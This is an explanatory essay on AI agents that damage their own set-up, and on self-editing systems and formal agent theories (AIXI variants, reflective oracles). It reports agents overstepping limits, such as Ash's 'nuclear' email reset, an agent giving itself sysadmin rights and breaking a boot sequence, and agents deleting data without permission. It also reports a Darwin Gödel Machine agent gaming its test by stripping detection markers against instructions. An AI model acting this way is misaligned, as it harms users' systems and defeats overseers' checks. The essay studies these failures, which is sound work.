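Shapira and colleagues report the best-documented case of an agent damaging its own set-up. An agent called Ash, running on the model Kimi K2.5, had agreed to keep a secret for a researcher who was not its owner. The secret was a made-up password in an email. After Ash let slip that the secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for doing so.

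Ash looked for other ways and proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. The researcher told it to go ahead, and confirmed when Ash checked again. Ash then wrote, "Understood. Running the nuclear options: Email account RESET completed." But it had deleted the email set-up on its own machine, so it could no longer use its mail. The email was still on the provider's server, where Ash's owner could see it. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

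Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, the classic AI difficulty of working out what an action will change and what it will leave alone. They think Ash didn't realise that its owner would also lose use of the mail system. They may be right, but Ash seems to have known that the reset was drastic, since it called it nuclear and asked for confirmation. The next day it was still writing that "Nuclear options work". Its clearest mistake was not knowing that the email was on the provider's server, which meant it had no reason to wipe its own machine.

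The mailbox is also a poor stand-in for AIXI's processor, because Ash's computation didn't depend on it. Losing the mailbox was more like losing an arm, which AIXI can predict.

A similar caution applies to a well-known accident from 2024. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had an agent that connected to his Linux desktop over the network. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, the agent then decided to install updates, including a new kernel, the core of the operating system. When the machine didn't switch to the new kernel, the agent edited the settings of the program that starts the computer. Shlegeris was watching by then and was amused enough to let it continue, and afterwards the computer no longer started.

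The agent in this incident reached the desktop through a remote connection, so it was presumably running on another machine, though people often cite the incident as a case of an agent wrecking its own computer. The mistake was a bad one, but it would have been just as bad if a human technician had made it. If the agent had been running on the desktop, the damage would have stopped it too, but only at the next restart.

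### Counting the damage

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 reports from the public issue trackers of widely used AI coding tools and confirmed 547 real safety failures by hand. In 134 of them (about 24%), an agent destroyed data, code or system files without permission. In another 24 reports, an agent left the computer or the software release system unable to work.

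Over 65% of the failures happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. This is consistent with agents doing most damage when they have to change the environment they work in. In one report, an agent noticed that a process was using 401% CPU (about four cores at full load) and responded by launching more servers in the background. If the agent's own software was running on that machine, the extra servers were slowing the agent down too.

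Most of the damage was to users' projects, though, and Al Hasan and Biswas don't separate harm to the agent's own process from other harm to the system. Their method may even miss harm to the agent's process, because they left out six frameworks whose issue trackers consisted mainly of problems with the tools themselves, and they removed setup errors and bugs that had no effect on operations. A session that an agent has killed by accident looks like a fault in the tool, which is how Copilot CLI interpreted it. The numbers also come from people who chose to report a problem, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. We therefore can't use these numbers to work out how often an agent stops itself, let alone why.

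### What models know about themselves

Researchers have been testing models' knowledge of themselves for several years. The largest early test is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it contains over 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests models on both answering questions and following instructions.

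Later work has concentrated on whether a model can identify what people are using it for. *AI Awareness* (2025) groups the tests under three abilities: identifying whether the model is in training, evaluation or deployment, detecting important outside factors such as threats, and adapting its behaviour accordingly. The survey concludes that leading models accurately distinguish evaluation from deployment.

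An agent could pass all of these tests and still kill its own process. Knowing that it was deployed and serving a user would not have helped Copilot CLI tell which process was its own. High scores are still evidence that a model can represent some facts about itself, because a model that changes its answers when it is under review is using a fact about its own situation.

Some of this knowledge comes from training. *Taken out of context* (2023) considers how a model might discover that it is a language model. For example, its training data may include transcripts in which people test similar models, or it may find text by models like itself unusually easy to predict. Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of a test, without worked examples, and the models could then pass it. So a model that has read about agents killing their own processes might become more careful without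 having made that mistake itself, though it would still have to find out its process number in each session.

When Shapira and colleagues write that their agents lack a self-model, they mean that the agents can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them or when they should hand over to their owner. They place the agents at the third of six levels of autonomy, where an agent can carry out well-defined tasks but lacks this ability. This differs from the anvil problem, since an agent could have this weakness and still represent its own hardware perfectly. But the weakness could make the anvil problem more harmful, because an agent that overrates its competence is less likely to check what a command will do.

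### Telling the agent what it runs on

An experiment could separate the possible explanations by giving the agent the missing fact. Engineers would put the agent's software on a disposable machine and ask it to stop a frozen web server, rebuild an app and run some tests. Several processes would have the same name, including the frozen server and process 4121, which runs the agent's software. The agent could kill them all with one command, or take an extra step to identify the frozen server first. A separate program would record what happens, because the agent may shut itself down before it can report.

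In some runs the engineers tell the agent nothing about process 4121. In others they mention early in the session, without adding a warning, that this process runs the software that carries out the agent's commands. The agent then does an hour of other work before it gets to the frozen server. If it spares process 4121 much more often when told, then it didn't know what the process did in the runs where it wasn't told.

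If telling it makes no difference, the cause could be either a lapse or a structural error. To find out which, the engineers need more runs, in which process 4121 belongs to a second agent that will do the rebuild and the tests. The first agent runs elsewhere and only has to stop the server, and the engineers tell it about the second agent at the same point in the session. A forgetful agent will kill the second agent's process about as often as its own. A Cartesian agent will leave that process running, because it recognizes that another agent needs it, but will still kill its own.

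| Explanation | Told nothing | Told the process is its own | Told the process is the second agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Often kills it | Rarely kills it | Rarely kills it |
| Lapse | Often kills it | Often kills it | Often kills it |
| Structural error | Often kills it | Often kills it | Rarely kills it |

The test can be small. Suppose the agent kills its own process in 30 of 100 runs when it isn't told which process is its own, and in 2 of 100 when it is. If the information had no effect, a difference this big would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. If the agent still killed its own process in 27 of the 100 runs where it was told, the engineers could rule out ignorance as the main cause and look at the runs with the second agent.

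Merely mentioning a process may make the agent careful with it. To check, the engineers could tell the agent in some runs that process 4121 is a log viewer that nobody needs. If it spares the log viewer too, the mention alone explains the effect. They could also repeat the fact about the server just before the agent deals with it. This reminder should help an agent that had forgotten, but it would make no difference to a Cartesian one.

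The agent might also have learned a simple rule against killing its own process, without foreseeing what would happen if it did. AIXI can avoid an anvil in the same way, by treating it as an exception. To test for this, the engineers could tell the agent truthfully that another program will restart it within a second, with its full record and its place in the task. Killing all the processes at once is then the quickest way to do the job. An agent that foresees the result will do that, while one that follows the rule will still take the extra step to spare its own process. The same test would work for the settings file and the stored memory. The results might well differ, because an agent can know which process it runs in without knowing that a change to its settings will restart it.

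## How do systems that edit their own code or weights avoid breaking themselves?

An agent that deliberately edits its own program can break it in many more ways than by killing the wrong process. Either the agent has to predict which edits would be fatal, or something else has to catch them. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, uses a description of its own hardware to make these predictions. The self-editing systems engineers have built since then rely mostly on an outside program that tests each new version.

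### Proof before every rewrite

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes software with two parts. One part deals with the world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs that a rewrite of the software would be useful. It reasons from axioms, written into the software by its designers, that describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial program is, how the environment may respond, and what earns reward. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own text.

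The machine carries out a rewrite only after it has proved a theorem of the form

$$u(\text{switch to the new program at } t_1) \;>\; u(\text{keep the old program at } t_1)$$

where $u$ is the expected reward for the rest of the machine's life, taking into account the time that computation uses up. Keeping the old program includes the option of finding a better rewrite tomorrow, so the theorem says that switching now is better than waiting. The new program's own later rewrites count towards the left side, so the proof covers those too.

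The proof doesn't guarantee that the new program will keep all of the old one's abilities. If pressing a single lever forever brings the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

The machine must also ignore every change it can't prove is an improvement, which excludes most of the useful ones. For example, whether a coding agent would work better with a new tool for running tests depends on how its language model was trained, and nobody can derive that from axioms. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) remarks that nobody had found a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived, but those agents don't require proofs.

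### What false axioms would do

A correct proof from a false axiom can lead to a false conclusion. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms is about the instruction pointer, the number that identifies a processor's next instruction. Under this axiom, the pointer goes up by one at every step of the machine's life except when there is a jump or an overflow, with no exception for a crushed processor. A machine with this axiom could prove that its program would keep running after an anvil fell on it, unless it had other axioms under which the anvil would end its life.

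The designers of a Gödel machine can add axioms about what would destroy it. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that dies if it runs out of fuel or falls off a cliff. AIXI's formula has no place for such facts. The Gödel machine does, but its designers have to get the facts right.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 points per step, for a total of 500, and a rewrite of its program would raise that total to 510. If writing the new program to memory fails with probability $q$, and a failure leaves no working program, the expected total after a rewrite is $510(1-q)$ points. The rewrite is therefore worthwhile only if $q$ is below about 2%. But under the machine's axioms, memory never fails, so the machine can prove that the rewrite is useful. If the true failure rate is 5%, making the rewrite lowers its expected total from 500 points to 484.5.

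A false axiom can also cause a contradiction. The machine can read part of its memory and add the contents to its proof as a theorem. If the axioms imply that a certain cell holds a 0 and the machine reads a 1, it has two contradictory theorems. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that erasing the whole program would be useful. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, so it doesn't cover this case.

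Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should reason about probabilities, because all physical hardware makes errors. If the machine is only 99% certain of a prediction, seeing the prediction fail creates no contradiction. But a machine whose axioms put $q$ at 0.1% would still make the harmful rewrite.

Schmidhuber prefers proofs to tests because his machine has only one life, and testing a single program could take all of it. Software on an ordinary computer doesn't have this problem, because engineers can copy it.

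### Editing a copy

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a small Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the Python program changes. Each round has five steps:

1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
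2. A second language model reads the parent's code and its record of a failed task, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code. The result is a child, and the parent's old version stays in the archive.
4. The outer program tests the child on 10 coding tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it is among the best.
5. Children that run and can still edit code enter the archive. The outer program discards the rest.

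After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench and on o3-mini for Polyglot. Both models are now old, so the gains are more interesting than the scores.

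Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. At one child per round, that is 41 out of 80, so the other 39 had lost the ability. If an agent had edited its only copy ten times with the same risk each time, it would have had about a 0.13% chance (1 in 800) of still being able to edit code. In the actual system, each edit that broke this ability led to one failed test.

These failures are weak evidence that the agents had a Cartesian picture of themselves. The second model's instructions included the agent's code, an explanation of what each file did, and a warning against loops that could run forever and leave the agent stuck. So some of the knowledge about fatal edits came from the engineers. The agents also had little reason to be careful, since the old version survived whatever happened to the child, and they might have been more cautious if they had been editing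 their only copy.

### What the archive adds to the test

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, which kept only the latest agent that could still edit code. This version also discarded fatal edits, but reached only 23% on SWE-bench. The archive therefore helps mainly with edits that leave a working but worse agent. It lets the system go back to an older agent instead of building every later agent on the bad edit. It also lets the system keep a weak agent that may lead to a better one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

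In another version, the first agent made all the edits, so improvements in coding skill never helped with later edits. This version reached 39%. Only 32.5% of its children could still edit code, the same share as in the version without the archive.

The improved agents seem to have broken fewer of their children, but this may be because they had better editing tools rather than because they foresaw the damage. The first agent's tool could only overwrite a whole file, and the system later invented one that replaces a single passage. An agent with the second tool is less likely to break a file by accident, even if it understands its own program no better.

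The outer program also limits how long each agent can run. If a child contains an endless loop, the time limit stops it without anyone having to predict the loop.

### Weights that the model cannot read

A language model can also change its own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. For example, the model reads a passage and lists its implications. Ordinary training then adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce that list.

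The outer program then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. If the notes led to better answers, the program trains the model to write more notes of that kind. After two rounds of this training, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. Training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

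The effect of a set of notes depends on the model's weights when it trains on them. But Zweiger and colleagues point out that the weights are too large to put in the model's context, the text it can read at one time. Their model had about 7 billion weights. The model therefore edits a part of its substrate that it can't inspect, and learns which notes work from the scores of the updated models. These scores can go out of date as the weights change, so the researchers always collected new ones from the current model.

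*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that in SEAL the model chooses only the training data and a few settings. A fixed procedure does the rest. This keeps the model from accidentally replacing all its weights with zeros, but it can still choose training data that does harm.

Zweiger and colleagues found that the updates made the model forget. They gave it a series of passages, updating it after each one and retesting it on the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though it never collapsed completely. The reward had depended only on questions about the new passage, so notes that helped with that passage could still earn full reward even if they made the model worse on ten others.

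*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that tests each edit for forgetting and can reject it or scale it down. If a gate compares each version only with the one before it and allows a loss of up to 1% of earlier skills, 50 edits that each lose 1% will all pass, but only about 61% of those skills will remain. A gate that compared each version with a stored copy of the original would detect the decline after the second edit.

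### Speeding up the machine that trains the model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, edits the programs and circuits that its own models depend on. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. Language models then propose changes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system compiles and scores each new version, and adds only correct programs with high scores to its database as material for further changes.

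Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report three improvements to Google's own computing systems:

- **A new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres.** According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.
- **A better way to split up large matrix multiplications.** This made an important component of Google's Gemini models 23% faster and shortened the training of the model that AlphaEvolve itself uses.
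- **A simpler circuit for Google's AI chips.** Google has included it in the design of a later chip.

AlphaEvolve needed little knowledge of the hardware to do this. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that nobody gave it any hardware details for the matrix multiplications. It tried different ways of splitting the calculation and received the running times automatically. A slow version scored badly whether or not the language model understood why it was slow.

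The circuit needed a different kind of check, because a fast chip is useless if it gives wrong answers. Novikov and colleagues describe the new circuit as functionally equivalent to the old one, meaning it gives the same output for every input. Testing can rarely establish equivalence. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and trying a billion per second would take 585 years. Chip designers therefore commonly use software that proves two circuits equivalent. Such proofs are practical because a circuit's rules are few and exact, unlike the effects of a new tool on a coding agent.

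A good score is only as reliable as the evaluator that produces it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design small programs that monitor a model's internal activity. In a typical project, results on held-out data lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was improving, so the researchers had to find out why before a larger run. Customers can now use AlphaEvolve through Google's cloud service, where they choose the measures themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

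| System | What it edits | Where knowledge of the substrate comes from | What guards against a harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Any of its software | Axioms written by its designers | The machine can't prove that the edit is useful |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code around a fixed model | Coding tests and the engineers' instructions | The outer program discards the child |
| SEAL | The model's weights | The updated model's scores | The update procedure is fixed, and bad edits earn no reward |
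| AlphaEvolve | Programs and circuits its models use | Compilation and measured performance | The evaluator rejects the program |

An agent could also learn about its substrate by observing itself. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a robot from 2006 that continuously inferred a model of its own body's shape and used it to recover after damage. The model covered the robot's body but not its processor, so a Cartesian agent could have learned it too. None of the three built systems in the table needs such a model to recover from a fatal edit, because the outer process keeps running when the edited version fails.

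### When the agent can influence its judge

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the archive or the rule that picks parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed to save computing time, and suggest letting agents edit them in future.

Some later systems make more of the process editable. In *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, a single program contains both the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes, and the system can edit all of it. A bad edit may therefore damage how the system makes later edits. The system can still recover if a separate program tests the results and keeps the old versions.

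The danger is much greater if edits can change the test or the archive. Suppose an agent accidentally changes the test so that every child gets full marks. If about half of all edits are fatal, a broken child will soon enter the archive because the test can no longer detect faults.

An agent can also defeat a test that it can't edit. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to fix a fault in which the language model invented results instead of using its tools. The test detected invented results by markers that the model copied from its records of real tool use. One agent removed the markers from these records, despite instructions not to change them. It scored a perfect 2.0 without fixing the fault, while the best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. The test's code was hidden from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they could see it.

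A fatal edit could pass in the same way if the outer program only checks for the message "I am running", because a child could print this message and do nothing else. The 10 coding tasks are a better test because a broken child can't solve them.

An agent is least protected when it edits the process that is running it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two systems that change while they run. Gödel Agent replaces parts of its program in memory, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task. If such an edit stops the process, the agent can't undo it, so a separate program has to restart the agent from an older version.

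Schmidhuber's earlier learning programs had a similar weakness. They used a method that undid any self-change that had not led to faster reward. But the learner's own policy decided when to run this method, so a change that stopped the learner would also have stopped the repair. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible safeguard, a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest and that no agent can modify.

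There is little evidence yet on how well agents cope when their editor can change too. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies failures that persist through self-improvement, but it keeps the editor fixed to isolate changes in the program that does the tasks.

### Damage that appears after the test

A child can also pass an honest test and fail later. Suppose an edit gives the child a fault that stops it on one task in 1,000. It has an 82% chance of completing 200 test tasks without stopping. If it then does 10,000 tasks for its users, it will stop about ten times.

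By the time anyone notices a fault, the version that introduced it may have many descendants with the same fault. If version 12 introduced the fault and version 30 fails, going back to version 29 won't help. The engineers have to find the last version without the fault. Once they know how to trigger it, they can test a version near the middle, rule out half the versions and repeat with the rest, which takes about five tests for 30 versions. They can then go back to version 11, but only if the archive still contains it.

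An edit can also do late damage by producing an agent that does its tasks well but makes poor edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, addresses this by judging an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This gives the system more time to discover that an edit was harmful. But if the descendants face the same kinds of task as their ancestor, a fault that none of these tasks triggers will still go unnoticed.

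### When no intact copy remains

The Darwin Gödel Machine is easy to restore because its archive contains only small programs. The language model runs on its provider's servers, where the agents' edits can't damage it. Zhang and colleagues imagine later versions that retrain their own model, which would need to archive the weights as well. This is practical for a model the size of SEAL's. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes about 14 gigabytes, and 80 copies take about 1.1 terabytes.

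When a system that edits itself keeps backup copies, where it stores them matters more than how many it has. If an edit can wipe a disk, 80 copies on that disk are no safer than one. Someone also has to protect the program that restores the copies.

Without an intact copy, an agent is in the same position as Schmidhuber's machine with its single life, and it has to estimate the danger before it acts. Suppose an agent expects to earn 500 points with its present program, and its edits are as risky as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Editing its only copy would be worthwhile only if a successful edit raised its later reward to at least 975 points. If it can edit a copy instead, the edit is worth trying whenever the expected gain outweighs the resources the test uses. A Cartesian agent would not distinguish between these cases, and might risk its only copy for a bonus of 0.1 points.

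## Can a theory of agency do without the boundary?

An agent with no spare copy has to predict how being edited or hit by an anvil would affect it, which AIXI's formula doesn't allow. Some researchers keep most of the formula but let the agent predict its own actions. Others start with a physical world and look for the agent inside it.

### One distribution for actions and percepts

AIXI's programs receive the agent's actions as input, so an action is never evidence for or against a program. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant called joint AIXI, whose hypotheses have to predict the actions as well as the percepts. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, it gives the next percept the probability

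$$\xi(e_t \mid h,a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h,a_t)\;\nu(e_t \mid h,a_t), \qquad w_\nu(h,a_t) = \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h,a_t)}{\xi(h,a_t)}$$

Here $w_\nu$ is the starting weight of the hypothesis $\nu$, and $\nu(h,a_t)$ is the probability $\nu$ assigned to everything so far, including the agent's latest action. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's behaviour well.

This can spoil the agent's predictions even in a very simple environment. At each step the agent presses 0 or 1, and its reward equals the number it pressed. Suppose joint AIXI has only two hypotheses, with equal weight. The echo hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses and predicts that each reward will equal the action. The other predicts every action correctly but treats the rewards as coin tosses.

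Both hypotheses give each step a probability of 1/2, so their relative odds are the same after every full step. Once joint AIXI has seen its latest action, the rival is twice as likely as the echo hypothesis, and the agent gives the correct reward a probability of only 2/3, even after a million steps. The original AIXI would judge both hypotheses on the rewards alone, and after ten steps it would favour the echo hypothesis by 1,024 to 1.

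A hypothesis that predicted the actions as the rival does and the rewards as the echo does would soon beat both. Joint AIXI's full class contains such a hypothesis whenever a program can generate the actions, so the failure requires actions that no program could generate. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 how an adversary could construct such a sequence using the predictor's own probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter use their result to derive a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's probability for all the correct rewards together falls to 0, although the rule never changes. AIXI's probability for the same rewards never falls below the echo program's starting weight.

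Normalising the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 repairs some of this. In any deterministic environment, the probability that the normalised version gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, whoever chooses the actions, so the predictor learns the echo. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Normalisation also removes the missing probability that AIXI could treat as a chance of death.

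Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave if it chose its own actions. The adversary picked the bad sequence to fool the predictor, and an agent choosing actions for reward might never produce it. The positive result covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes, so an agent could predict all of these correctly and still be wrong about a button it never presses.

Better theorems about prediction would not remove the Cartesian error. Joint AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, so, like AIXI, it plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step. Even if it has learned that its actions become random near a magnet, it will still plan as if it will act perfectly next to one.

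### An oracle for machines that consult it

The universal predictor gives the best available forecast of joint AIXI's actions. A hypothesis that used this forecast for the actions and then predicted an echo would protect the agent from the adversary, but the forecast is too hard to compute for such a hypothesis to belong to the class. AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses for a similar reason.

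Giving every hypothesis access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, doesn't normally help. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that even with the oracle, no program can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the enlarged class. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this problem because they sometimes answer at random.

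A question to a reflective oracle names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a number $p$, and asks whether the machine is more likely than $p$ to print a 1. The machine may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. For each machine and input there is a number $q$ such that the oracle's probability of answering "yes" is

$$O(T,x,p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p < q \\ 0 & \text{if } p > q \end{cases}$$

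For a machine that always prints a 0 or a 1, $q$ is the probability that it prints a 1. If $p$ equals $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

A contrary machine asks the oracle whether the machine has a more than 50% chance of printing a 1, then does the opposite. Always answering "yes" would be wrong, because the machine would always print a 0, and always answering "no" would be wrong because it would always print a 1. So the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose its answer. The machine then prints a 1 exactly half of the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly 50%.

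An agent can choose its actions in the same way, by asking the oracle whether red has a higher expected reward than blue. The agent is then a coin-tossing machine with access to the oracle, so it belongs to the class of machines it reasons about.

The world used to prove AIXI uncomputable no longer leads to a contradiction when the agent is reflective. That world runs a copy of the agent and gives no reward until the agent's action differs from the copy's. If a reflective agent knows it is in this world and its policy is to press red, the copy will press red too, so pressing blue would be better. If its policy is to press blue, pressing red would be better. The only consistent policy is to press each button with probability one half. The agent and its copy choose independently, so there is a 99.9% chance that their actions differ at least once in ten steps.

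Nobody could build a reflective oracle, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that a program can approximate one. The program's guesses eventually approach the right answers, though it can't tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter still count being able to approximate the oracle in favour of reflective AIXI, the version of AIXI whose hypotheses can use it, because nobody has shown that the original AIXI is as easy to approximate without letting it take slightly worse actions.

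The oracle also defeats the adversary in the echo environment. With the oracle, the class includes the hypothesis that relies on the predictor's forecasts, and Kusum uses this to prove that the predictor learns the echo no matter who chooses the actions. The result also covers rules that involve chance. If the rule's description and a fixed overhead total 100 bits, the predictor will make an expected total of at most about 3,500 forecasts that miss the correct probability by more than ten percentage points, however long the sequence runs.

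Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles mainly for games. If two players each try to predict the other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither simulation ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to strategies in the class. They also prove that certain players who explore by Thompson sampling, even if they don't know the rules at the start, come close to an equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing strategy.

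Reflective AIXI can consider a world in which a physical copy of it runs on a server and stops when someone deletes its files. But enlarging the hypothesis class doesn't change the rest of AIXI's formula, which still takes a maximum over actions at every later step of the agent's lifetime. The agent therefore still plans as if it will choose the best action at each of those steps.

The oracle also changes how the agent can represent death. If a program stops printing after an anvil falls, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some percept that the definition doesn't specify. It could be a black screen with no reward or a bright one with the maximum reward. To avoid the anvil, a reflective agent must therefore rely on the programs in its class that keep printing zero rewards after the anvil falls.

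### Replacing the later maxima with predictions

Self-AIXI, an agent from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), has no later maxima. Catt and colleagues wanted to save computation. AIXI searches through all its possible futures at every step, then discards the results and starts again. Self-AIXI learns what it tends to do and uses this as its forecast. It has one set of beliefs, $\xi$, about its environment and another, $\zeta$, about its own policy, and it takes the action

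$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q$ is the expected reward from taking the action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. Each action it takes becomes evidence about its policy, so it gradually learns to predict its own improvements.

The calculation can now include damage. Suppose again that pressing the blue button may jam the agent's controller. Blue is worth 13.2 points if the controller keeps working and 6 if it jams, while red is worth 10. AIXI always values blue at 13.2, so it presses blue. If Self-AIXI otherwise expects to play well, it presses red when it assigns a probability above about 44% to being stuck on blue afterwards.

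An agent that predicts its own choices can also see the value of an upgrade. If the slow machine that turned down a faster processor made such predictions, it would learn from its record that it succeeds 60% of the time. It would then accept the upgrade if it expected that rate to rise to 90%.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected reward of Self-AIXI approaches that of AIXI if Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies it considers and is "sensible off-policy". The second condition limits how far the agent's prospects can fall short of the best possible after an action it wouldn't normally take. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. They didn't give a class that meets the first condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one using reflective oracles. Catt and colleagues' theorems don't address whether a theory of agency can do without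 the boundary.

Wyeth objects that the second condition practically assumes the conclusion. In his example, which he credits to a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 5 points, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. The best plan is to jump in and swim. But if the agent thinks it has only a 40% chance of choosing to swim, it values jumping at 4 points, so it stays put and never finds out that it would have swum.

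AIXI would jump in at once because it assumes that all its later choices will be good. That assumption helps it here but harms it in the anvil problem. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, since an agent whose design guarantees that it trusts its later choices can't foresee that something might interfere with them.

He proposes an agent called self-reflective AIXI, which combines one distribution over actions and percepts with a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step choice. If the oracle's class contains the environment, the agent's policy and the pattern of interference, the agent learns to predict its actions as they actually turn out. If the interference also leaves every action with some minimum probability, the agent's estimates approach the true values of its actions, including the effects of damage. Such a robot could learn that radioactive rooms make it misbehave, provided it recovered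 often enough to collect the evidence.

It would not cope with swapped cables, though. To move its left arm, it would keep sending "left", which would move the right arm. Hardened AIXI recomputes its past choices, so it would learn to send "right". Wyeth accepts this difference because he thinks a decision theory should tell us which action we want if we have control. He also tried to prove that a self-reflective agent is nearly optimal if it is nearly certain to keep choosing as it does now. He has since marked this theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

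### Learning from similar machines

A self-predicting agent that has never been hit by an anvil has no record of how it behaves when that happens, so it would have to learn from what happens to other machines. AIXI had trouble with this because, even after watching anvils fall on 100 robots of the same make as its own, it had no particular reason to connect what happened to them with its own choices.

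*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers such a reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, including themselves. A universe in which 101 robots run the same program has a shorter description than one in which the last robot is an exception. An agent that prefers short descriptions will therefore expect similar agents, including itself, to behave similarly in similar situations.

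They apply this reasoning to cooperation. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. In classical game theory, an agent should defect, because defecting earns it one more point whatever the copy does. But an agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's. If it thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability $s$, it expects $2s$ points from cooperating and $3-2s$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is above 75%.

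Meulemans and colleagues assume that the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called the grain of truth. They prove that, under this assumption, their agents come close to a state in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs. They then use reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that meets the condition and includes every computable universe.

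These are results about other agents. The framework can still represent hardware damage, since a universe in which an anvil makes the agent's later actions random is a valid hypothesis. But the framework doesn't guarantee that the agent will believe this hypothesis in time. The agent's predictions are guaranteed to converge only for the life it actually leads, so an agent that has never gone near an anvil can predict that life perfectly and still be wrong about what an anvil would do.

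### The five-and-ten problem

Self-prediction also creates a difficulty that AIXI doesn't have. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the ten, it assigns a probability of 0 to taking the five. To work out what it would get by taking the five, it would have to divide 0 by 0.

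An agent that reasons by logic may even take the five. Suppose it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if it proves that the five brings more, and otherwise takes the ten. Let $P$ be the claim "If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing".

If there were a proof of $P$, the agent would find it and take the five. That would make the first half of $P$ true. The second half would also be true, because in logic "If A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent's rules are simple enough for it to prove this. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if one can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, one can also prove $P$. So a proof of $P$ exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake,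 because taking the five makes $P$ true.

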